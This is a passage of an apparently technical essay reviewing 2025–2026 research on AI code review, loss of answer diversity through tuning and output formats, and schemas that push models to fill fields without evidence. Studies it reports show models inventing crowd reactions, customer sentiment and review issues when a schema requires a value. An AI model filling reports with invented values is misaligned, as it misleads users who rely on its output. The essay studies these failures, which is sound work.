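Figures for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, or for GPT-4 Turbo, shouldn't be applied to the tools that companies use in late 2026. The closest recent figure comes from *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), in which experts assessed 150 comments from 11 AI review tools against the full diff and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. A comment can be true without identifying an issue, so the other 39.3% are not all hallucinations. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell review tools, but the experts didn't see how the developers had responded or what the benchmark's automatic judge had decided.

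AI reviews still contain false statements. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested reviewers based on Codex, Claude and OpenCode on instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. In one file, a human reviewer had noticed a reference to a directory that didn't exist, but OpenCode listed the same reference among the file's good points. A developer who relied on that review would have been more confident in the error than with no review.

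Another example in the paper is less convincing. Codex and Claude both said that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, and the paper treats this as an invention because the human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. But Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the tools may have been right when they were run and wrong only for the date of the human review. A test that replays old pull requests has to specify the date as of which claims are judged.

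### Are generic comments a form of mode collapse?

Some of the evidence suggests that models return to the same points whatever the diff. Crupi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo made some very general remarks in almost every review. Its unmatched comments raised bugs, robustness or error handling in 126 of the 179 pull requests. In the Gerrit study, 20% of Llama 2's questions and 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's were about exceptions, compared with 3% of human questions. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues studied either suggested code improvements or reported defects, whereas human reviewers also asked about the reasons for a change, discussed tests and passed on project knowledge.

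None of these studies compared a base model with its chat-tuned version, so the link to tuning is an inference. Amorim and colleagues attribute their models' preference for tidy style to RLHF, but they did not test a model without it. The studies also did not measure how much the meaning of a model's reviews varied across repeated reviews of the same diff.

Other explanations fit at least as well. A model that sees only one file may have little to offer beyond generic advice. A prompt that asks for a list of issues encourages the model to list several, even when the change has only one. Product design matters too. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 99% of comments from Cursor reported defects, compared with 20% of those from Claude Code. Both tools are chat-based, so such a large gap probably comes more from their instructions and filters than from a general effect of chat tuning.

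Liu and colleagues' results also count against blaming preference tuning alone. CCT5 wrote by far the most uninformative comments, and it was the only one of their three models not built from a chat-tuned model. The reasons may include its small size and its training on comments by human reviewers, who also write "Why is this needed?"

*ScholarPeer* (2026) measured the diversity of human and automated reviews of scientific papers. Human reviewers scored 0.43, models fine-tuned to write reviews scored about 0.01 to 0.02, and other automated systems scored up to 0.31. *ScholarPeer* describes the fine-tuned models' result as mode collapse. The result suggests that training on review examples can severely narrow reviews, but the study covered scientific papers rather than diffs and didn't isolate the effect of chat tuning.

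A direct test for code would collect many reviews of the same diffs from a base model and from its SFT and preference-tuned versions, then count the distinct valid issues each model raised. The base model would need a few example reviews to imitate. The test would also have to compare reviews of different diffs, because a model can raise five different issues about one change and then raise the same five about the next.

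## 2026: training data and the requested format are shown to matter

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues made this kind of comparison for tasks other than code review. The developers of Olmo 3 had published a copy of the model after every training stage, so the researchers could measure how much variety each stage removed. Other researchers kept the model fixed and changed the form of the request to test whether a chat layout or JSON also makes the answers less varied.

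### Three ways of tuning one base model

Olmo 3 describes three lines of models tuned from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples, all written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning, with separate versions rewarded for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

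The fifteen test tasks ranged from summaries and programming to fiction and contested questions of value. The researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of a model's sixteen answers to a prompt, excluding any written reasoning. The table shows the change at each step, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
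|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods and ended with about the same diversity, but lost it at different steps. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Two related teacher models write similar answers, so a model trained to imitate them learns a narrow range. DPO then had little diversity left to remove from Think, but more to remove from Instruct.

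However, the developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and a second round of SFT on broader data raised this to 62%. This is good evidence that SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. Because the two lines differ in their starting point as well as their data, comparing them doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data.

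RL-Zero's 93% came with lower accuracy. Its versions got 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for Think. In fiction, a judging model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, so RL-Zero probably kept its variety there because training had barely changed how it wrote. In the Instruct line, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where the reward favours whichever correct method is already most common.

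Wording often became more varied, in stories and other tasks. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the final Think model's diversity score for wording rose from 0.24 to 0.74, while its score for meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.09. This pattern was strongest in open-ended tasks. On GSM8K and in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, wording became less varied along with meaning.

### Errors removed and real narrowing

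Training that removes errors also reduces the variety of a model's answers. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and compared the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.15 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 80% of the drop would be real narrowing and the rest would come from the missing errors.

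| Task | Share of the drop that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

The low figures for code are consistent with Shypula and colleagues' finding that preference-tuned models can write a greater number of distinct working programs. However, the figures may be too low, because the main measure uses embeddings designed for ordinary text. When the researchers instead compared the structure of working HumanEval programs, those written by Think were fairly similar to one another.

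Variety among right answers helps when someone samples a model repeatedly. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49% on a single attempt. Taking the most common of sixteen answers added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose right answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

### Why hiding the reasoning did not restore variety

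Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning causes the narrowing, since it could lead a model through the same steps every time. They started each of the Think model's replies with an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to its answer. On GSM8K, diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, compared with 0.172 for the base model. Accuracy was 18 points lower without reasoning.

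Their explanation is that SFT had already changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a way that made other answers less likely. The same weights produce the answer whether or not the model reasons first. Reasoning helped the model carry out its usual approach correctly, and without it the model mostly made more mistakes with the same approach.

In the paper's detailed results, hiding the reasoning restored much of the diversity of summaries, which contradicts its conclusion that this didn't restore diversity on any task. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. Some of the added variety was probably worthless, because the share of news summaries that a judging model preferred to a reference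 summary fell by 48 points. Still, the claim that the narrowing comes entirely from the weights is too strong for summaries.

### The chat template

Before a user's words reach a chat model, software wraps them in a template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the assistant should reply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety in the model's responses. They gave the same requests, with the full template and as plain text, to five chat-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters each.

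The nine tasks included explaining things, finishing stories and recommending books. The plain request produced more variety than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3, removing the template raised the average semantic distance on one story task from 0.19 to 0.38, and the entropy of book recommendations from 1.5 to 4.0. In another test, models were asked for random news headlines. The headlines covered sport, health and politics without the template, but were almost all about science with it.

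The special markers caused only part of the loss of variety. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones in the same layout, variety improved only modestly. A prompt that had no markers but still labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant" produced more variety, though much less than the plain request. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template increased the variety of travel recommendations but cut the entropy of book recommendations from 2.2 to 1.0.

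This resembles what janus saw in 2022, when text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers evenly once the prompt looked like a Python session. During tuning, the template appears next to thousands of assistant answers, so it may become a cue for that style of answer.

A chat model may simply answer badly without its template, and the bad answers would count as variety in the diversity scores. Some of the results support this objection. Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on examples in the usual template, and it got 39% of GSM8K problems right when tested with the template and 24% without it.

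A copy tuned on the same examples with no template, so that training and use matched, got 44% right on GSM8K. Its explanations were more varied than those of either other version (0.59, compared with 0.46 with the template and 0.52 without). A model can therefore follow instructions without chat markers and lose less variety. However, the copy was slightly worse than the templated model at programming, and its book recommendations were less varied. Most users of commercial models can't remove the template, because the provider adds it, but they can usually choose the form of the answer.

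### A census of one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), Cornell Tech researcher Tapan Parikh gave models requests such as "Name a tree" and required one-word replies. This format makes repeated answers easy to count, because nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Every common tree is a correct answer, so tuning cannot reduce variety by removing errors.

The first version of the census covered 44 models and 31 prompts. Thirty prompts named a category, and the last was just "Pick a word". By October 2026, the census had grown to 105 models and 96 prompts, and "oak" made up 95% of all tree answers. By comparison, 31% of American students named oak first in a study from around 2004. Oak was just as dominant when models could reply at any length, so the one-word limit did not cause the agreement.

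Each answer gets a score called surprisal, which is high if other models rarely give that answer:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n(a) + 1) / (N + V) ].

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers, including those from the model being scored. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

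Suppose 31 other models each name a tree four times, giving 124 answers: 111 oaks, 7 maples, 3 pines and 3 birches. N + V is 128, so oak scores −log₂(112/128), or 0.19 bits, and maple scores −log₂(8/128), or 4 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as common among the other models. A model that answers oak three times and maple once averages (3 × 0.19 + 4)/4, or about 1.14 bits. If it had answered oak every time, it would average 0.19 bits.

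Surprisal measures how much a model's answers differ from those of other models, not how much its own answers vary. A model that outputs "gouda" every time someone asks for a cheese has high surprisal but no variety.

### The same questions in JSON

Parikh's *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (July 2026) repeated the original 31 prompts with the 44 models and changed only the requested form of the reply. Each model had to return JSON, such as `{"word": "oak"}`, instead of one word. Every model again answered each prompt four times at temperature 1. Parikh compared JSON answers only with other JSON answers, so the difference in form could not itself affect the scores.

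Average surprisal over all the prompts fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, a modest effect which means that a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models. The most dramatic result in the study was for "Pick a word", where the share of "serendipity", the most common answer, rose from 41% to 64% and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

Only six of the 44 models changed by more than chance could explain, and all six became more conventional. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell the most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Models that already gave the usual answers, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, had little room to fall and barely changed. Very high scores tend to drop by chance on a second measurement, but Parikh calculated that this would account for only about 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's change.

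Asking for JSON mostly made the most common plain-chat answers even more common. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. In the other three, the top plain-chat answer had been weak. For instance, ant made up 43% of the insect answers in plain chat, but butterfly was the most common answer in JSON.

Individual models sometimes behaved less predictably. The study identified 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an unusual answer in plain chat, and tested each one twenty more times in both plain chat and JSON. Using JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of these cases, often back to the common choice. It could also introduce an unusual answer, as when Claude Fable 5 was asked for a colour and never said "cerulean" in plain chat but said it every time in JSON.

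The diversity collapse in the study's title was mainly a loss of diversity between models. On average, a single model gave about 1.7 different answers out of four in plain chat and 1.6 in JSON (a share of 0.42 versus 0.39). By the definition of mode collapse used here, which concerns a single model's answers, the effect was small except in a few models.

### JSON and XML compared with other formats

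Parikh also tried four other forms: XML, which puts the answer between two tags; YAML, which writes it after a label and a colon; CSV, which puts it in a row under a heading; and a word in square brackets, which is not a data format. The changes in surprisal below include only models that used the requested form at least 90% of the time, because a model that ignores the form can seem original when its output is only malformed.

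| Requested form | Change in surprisal from plain chat | "Serendipity" as a share of answers to "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

Brackets made answers slightly less conventional, so not every fixed structure narrows answers. A category-by-category comparison found a statistically significant difference between JSON and YAML. Developers train chat models to produce JSON and XML when calling other software, whereas the models mostly only read YAML and CSV. Parikh therefore suspects that training in tool use taught the models to give safe, standard values in the formats tools expect.

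The results for "Pick a word" complicate this explanation, since YAML concentrated those answers as much as JSON did. Models may also have learned from their original training text that data files tend to contain standard values. Comparing base models with their tuned versions in each format would help separate the two explanations. The study used only one wording for each format, so another wording of the JSON request might have a larger or smaller effect.

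### Why the decoder is not to blame

In the main JSON experiment, the models were only asked for JSON, and their answers still converged. The experiment didn't use constrained decoding, which blocks tokens, so it can't have removed the unusual answers.

A further test added schema enforcement for the 36 models whose providers supported it. Average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON, and 1.53 when the provider also enforced the schema, so almost all of the drop came from asking for JSON.

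This makes sense because the schema required text in the `word` field but did not restrict which text. Both "oak" and "willow" fit the schema, so enforcing it would not block either word. A schema that listed a few permitted trees would limit the choice to those. Providers enforce schemas in different ways, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one model.

Another possible explanation is that a provider lowers the temperature, without telling users, for requests that look like structured output. That would have made each model repeat itself much more, but how much each model repeated itself hardly changed.

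### How training and format fit together

In the Olmo experiments, most of the narrowing was in the weights, while in the format experiments, the answers changed even though the weights did not. These findings are compatible because the weights determine how a model responds to each requested format. Training can therefore leave a model with a narrower range of answers in JSON than in plain chat. Karouzos and colleagues removed only the written reasoning, so their test could not show whether a different format would have restored variety.

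The October version of the census supports the first half of this account. Parikh ran the 96 prompts on published checkpoints of three open models. In all three, SFT was the training stage that moved answers most towards those of other models. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, average entropy per category fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after SFT, or from about nine effective answers to two and a half. DPO and reinforcement learning lowered it by only another 0.26 bits, to 1.09.

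Some of the fall after SFT came from the model learning to answer at all. Checking the model's probabilities avoids this problem. Among the most popular answers in each category, the base model already gave the highest probability to other models' favourite 68% of the time. SFT didn't change that percentage, but it increased the favourite's probability.

The base version of Olmo 3.1 never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers to "Pick a word", but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those, a model calls an imaginary tool that returns a random word, and the tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. These examples could have taught the model to answer "serendipity" when asked for a random word, but so far this is only a correlation. Later training cut the word's share of answers to 2%, and two smaller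 models never produced it.

In the census, switching reasoning off in the 25 models that allow it raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits and made 22 of them less conventional. This result fits less well with the Olmo experiments, but the two tests measured different things. The census compares models with each other, while Karouzos and colleagues compared a model's answers with its own. The 25 models also offer a mode without reasoning, which the Think model was not trained for. Whether reasoning narrows answers probably depends on the model.

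One-word answers differ greatly from code reviews, where variety matters mainly in which problems the reviewer reports. Asking for JSON might make several companies' models more likely to report the missing log entry in the Java diff and overlook the return type. The census doesn't show that this happens, because its prompts contain almost no information, while a reviewer has a diff to work from. A direct test would be to ask the same models for reviews in prose and in JSON, then count the distinct valid problems in each.

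### Chat-tuned models that vary too much

Most of this research compares how much a tuned model varies with how much its base model does. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared models with people instead. It uses the probability C that two independent answers to the same question match, and divides the model's C by the human C to get a ratio R. C is the sum of the squared shares of the answers, so if people split evenly between two answers, their C is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. If a model splits 90% to 10%, its C is 0.82 and R is 1.64. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

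The researchers tested four small chat-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. The researchers also compared the structure of programs the models wrote to solve programming problems. Here both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with the lowest ratio at 0.74.

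The result for code is weaker than the one for surveys. The human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the models' extra variety probably came from errors. Before further tuning, one model also yielded a ratio for only 986 of the 2,647 problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With enough examples, the median ratios moved towards 1 from above and below. On the surveys, every model was within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it fell back towards 1.

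The paper also proves a limit on the mismatch. With p as the human distribution and q as the model's,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where KL is the divergence used in the theory of preference tuning. A model with a divergence of 0.01 can differ from people by at most 0.1 in its probability of repeating an answer. SFT that matches its training answers closely enough must therefore match their variety too. This fits the results from Olmo, where SFT on two teacher models' answers produced a narrow range and further SFT on broader data widened it.

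### A narrow default that prompting can override

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) separately measures default collapse, where a model nearly always gives the same answer by default, and loss of steerability, where it becomes less able to give a different answer on request. A model can have default collapse and still be steerable.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Within each run, training always favoured the same side. With SFT, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. As training went on, they stopped choosing the other side even when explicitly told to choose it. RLHF and DPO had similar effects.

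Few of these failures were due to refusal. In most, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues therefore gave the Llama models a little extra training on identifying the matching answer, and on nothing else. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models' default answers remained largely narrow. The prompts for recognising a view and for adopting it were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may reflect practice with the wording.

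A model that gives a narrow range of answers by default may therefore still be able to give others. For example, a code review model that always comments on logging might still check return types if prompted to. But these experiments deliberately pushed models toward one side, while ordinary tuning combines many aims, so ordinary tuning probably affects steerability less.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to widen the default itself. A developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that mix. If ordinary preference tuning would give perspective s a probability of p(s) and the developer's target is q(s), the new optimum is proportional to

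p(s)^(1 − α) · q(s)^α,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. Suppose ordinary tuning would produce a split of 99% to 1% and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the result is about 91% to 9%. The researchers have tried the method in only two small settings. In both, the model moved closer to its target mix on one value while still learning to favour the rewarded side of another.

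### Are newer assistants less uniform?

Some experienced users think that mode collapse has become less noticeable. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (April 2026), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote that older chat-tuned models feel strikingly "mode-collapsed" next to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In this account, the older models' answers were more generic, with sentences and paragraphs of more even length, while newer models more often change direction partway through. These are subjective impressions, and the post's title suggests that the greater range is not entirely an improvement.

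The census results for the same models suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 was the fourth most conventional of the 105 models, at 1.14 bits, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.39, compared with 2.06 for GPT-3.5. Both observations can be right, because nostalgebraist describes style and personality over long passages while the census records a single choice. Olmo 3's stories likewise became more varied in wording but not in meaning.

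The direction of change has also differed between companies. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional in the census with successive releases. Claude models did too at first, down to 1.00 bits for Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all. Several later Claude models were less conventional, including Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, though Opus 5.5 scored 1.35. Parikh found no significant overall trend when comparing only models of a similar class within each company's range.

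## 2026: required fields lead models to invent values

Asking for JSON makes answers only slightly less varied, but it can harm their accuracy more if the schema requires a value that the evidence doesn't supply. In July 2026, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by asking models questions that had no answer.

### The same question in three forms

Usman, an independent researcher, gave the models two kinds of input. One was a social media post with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text. The models had to describe how people had reacted. The other was a customer support ticket with details such as its priority, but its message read only "call audio not transcribed". The models had to describe what the customer had said.

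The input and the question stayed the same, but each model answered in three forms:

1. Prose of two to four sentences, where the model could simply say that there was no evidence.
2. JSON with escape values. Fields with a closed list of values allowed `insufficient_evidence`, while text fields and arrays (lists of entries) allowed null.
3. JSON with required fields and no escape values. For the posts, the schema demanded a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

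Any specific claim about the missing replies or the missing call was invented, so a short program could score the JSON. A language model judged the prose, and a second model's judgments matched 93% of the time. Usman also included posts with real replies and tickets with transcripts, to catch models that avoided answering even when the evidence was provided.

### What thirteen models returned

The table shows what share of answers about the posts contained an invention. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 for the JSON forms.

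| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (broke the schema in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (broke the schema every time) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B (a smaller version) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
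| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented something in one of 40 prose answers. With required fields, it never did so when it had an escape value and always did when it had none. It reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received. For the tickets, the rates were 0%, 0% and 100% in the same order, over 20 trials each.

The 100% is partly a result of the test's design. If a closed list has no honest value, every answer that fits the schema counts as an invention, so a model can avoid inventing only by breaking the schema. Haiku broke it every time, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. That is honest, but a program that expects JSON will fail. On the tickets, Opus returned JSON with its own structure, giving the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could at least read.

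Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but only GPT-5.5 went from inventing almost nothing to inventing constantly. Sonnet and the open models already invented reactions in most of their prose answers, and Haiku invented fewer under the strictest schema. The results also depended on the subject. Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields, but none of the three Claude models ever invented a customer's words or mood.

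For the most extreme results, the number of trials matters less than how the tests were set up. With 40 inventions in 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 100%. But one person constructed all the inputs, the inputs cover only two subjects, and the commercial models ran inside coding tools that may have added their own instructions.

### Escape values that went unused

Adding escape values stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing values but made little difference to most open models. The paper's summary slightly overstates this by saying that all nine ignored them, since the larger Gemma model invented nothing in 40% of trials.

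Usman then ran five open models under constrained decoding, with the escape value among the permitted tokens. All five invented something in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quotation, but used it twelve times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Typically, those twelve answers gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented quotation, then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

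Usman thinks the models don't use the escape value when doing so would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they may not have detected that the evidence was missing, since the same five models invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. An escape value can't help if the model doesn't detect that evidence is missing.

An instruction not to guess was also unreliable. In an earlier version of the task, a system prompt that forbade inferring sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0%, but only because it filled every field with null. This test had only ten trials per model, but it suggests that a team that adds a strict schema to a carefully worded prompt may make part of the prompt ineffective without noticing.

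### Closed lists, arrays and text fields

GPT-5.5's answers about the tickets show which fields caused the trouble:

| Required field | Trials with an invented value |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (closed list) | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (array with a minimum length) | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation (text) | 0 of 20 |

In the text field, the model wrote that no quotation was available. The sentiment field was a closed list that did not allow such a disclaimer, so the model inferred "frustrated" from the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. Software that reads only the sentiment field would record a frustrated customer and miss the disclaimer.

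When an array has a minimum length, the model must fill in entries even when there is nothing to report. Usman groups such arrays with closed lists as fields where no disclaimer fits, but the result of 3 in 20 suggests that the arrays are less harmful when their entries are text. They are probably worse when each entry must include a choice from a closed list and a number, as a review comment usually does.

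Some developers explicitly ask models to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models that when information for a required field is missing, they should enter "#" in text fields and choose the first value in closed lists that have no default. "#" is recognisable as a placeholder, but the first value in a list looks like a real answer. Under this rule, a code review schema that lists "critical" as its first severity would have every unknown severity marked as critical.

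### Valid JSON with wrong values

Models also put wrong values into valid JSON even when the right ones are available. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models questions whose answers were in the source. Their main measure, value accuracy, is the share of fields whose value exactly matches the right one. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, produced output that fitted the schema 99% of the time, but only 80% of its values were right, and 47% of its outputs were right in every field.

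The best value accuracy was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Some of the wrong values are hallucinations. For example, one output described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist", and a schema validator would accept either. The scoring also marks some values wrong that are not hallucinations, such as "United States" where the expected answer is "American", or the right values in the wrong order.

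In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models extract data from 35 PDF documents. For sports results, 90% of outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. This low pass rate exaggerates the errors because the benchmark scores a whole list of athletes as one field. No model produced any valid output for company reports, which used a schema of 369 fields.

Ferguson and colleagues also distinguish a null field from an absent one. They count a hallucination when the model supplies a value that the source lacks, and an omission when the model leaves out a value that the source contains. A reviewer's severity field needs the same distinction, because a severity that the evidence doesn't establish and one that the model left out need different fixes.

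Constrained decoding can't supply missing content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that it made every output from five small models valid and corrected prices that some had written as text instead of numbers. One task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model returned only the search, which passed because the schema required at least one action, not both. Another model returned both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

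### Does constrained decoding reduce accuracy?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether blocking tokens makes answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning problems but often helped when the model had to choose from a fixed list. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before working through the problem.

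Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts in the comparison did not match. One included an instruction to use "the tool" but did not name a tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 scored 77% on the last-letter task with structured output and 73% without it. Kurt's employer, .txt, develops software for structured output and so has an interest in the result, but the flaw in the prompt is obvious.

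In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. In six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Answering freely first and then converting the answer recovered most of the loss. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the researchers only requested a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

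*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) compared open models with and without blocking, using the same prompt and expected format. Blocking generally matched or improved accuracy, but some of the gain came only from putting answers in the exact form required. Gemma 2's JSON scored 87% on GSM8K with blocking and 0% without it, because almost none of the JSON written without blocking had that form.

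They also prove that blocking cannot lower the probability of the right answer under certain conditions. If P(y) is the probability of an answer y without blocking, and the schema permits y, its probability with blocking is

P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, given the part of y already written. No Z_t is above 1, so P_C(y) is at least P(y). An answer that the schema forbids has a probability of zero.

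The proof therefore depends on the schema permitting the right answer, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A required field without an escape value fails this condition whenever the right answer is that there isn't enough evidence. Suppose a model reviewing a harmless change assigns the severity "none" a probability of 95%, "low" 4% and "medium" 1%. If the schema permits only "low", "medium" and "high", Z is 0.05. The probability of "low" rises to 0.04/0.05, or 80%, and that of "medium" to 20%. The output doesn't show that "none" was originally the most probable value.

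A model may fill a required field with a wrong value even when the right one is permitted. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) asked three small Qwen3 models to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request. Constrained decoding lowered the share of correct "None" answers by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free answers. The drop was statistically significant in four of six combinations of model and language. Correct tool choices became more common in all six, so the constraint made the models more likely to name a tool.

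This is compatible with the proof. The scoring accepted unconstrained answers that gave an explanation before "None", while the constraint blocked such explanations. The models also always took the most likely token, whereas the proof concerns random sampling. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, lost 8.8 points in English and nothing measurable in Korean, so the effect may be small in the models that companies use for code review.

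A schema can also stop a model from investigating. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that several open models stopped calling tools when a schema was enforced, because it blocked the tokens that begin a tool call. An affected code reviewer could not open the user service to check the warning about SQL injection, but would still have to complete the form. The obvious remedy is to let the model call tools freely and enforce the schema only on its final report.

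### A review schema for a harmless change

Usman expects code review to show the same pattern as the posts and tickets in *PhantomFill* but did not test it. It may not, because the posts and tickets differed from each other and because a reviewer has real code to work from, which supplies the evidence for many of the fields.

Jin and Chen (2026) provide the closest evidence from code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the task's requirements. The models wrongly rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. They could still answer "yes" and skip the fix, so even an optional request for a correction may encourage fault-finding. However, the models reviewed whole functions, not diffs.

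Suppose a developer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, from `// Looks up teh user` to `// Looks up the user`, and changes nothing else. The reviewer must use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "issues": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "severity": { "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"] },
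          "line": { "type": "integer" },
          "claim": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["severity", "line", "claim"]
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["issues"]
}
```

The `minItems` rule forbids an empty list, so the reviewer has to report an issue with a harmless change. It might report that the comment doesn't explain what happens when a lookup fails. Or it might write "No problem found" in the claim, but it would still have to choose a severity and a line. A script would then post the claim on that line, and a dashboard would count one more low-severity issue.

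This version gives the reviewer honest alternatives:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "issues": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
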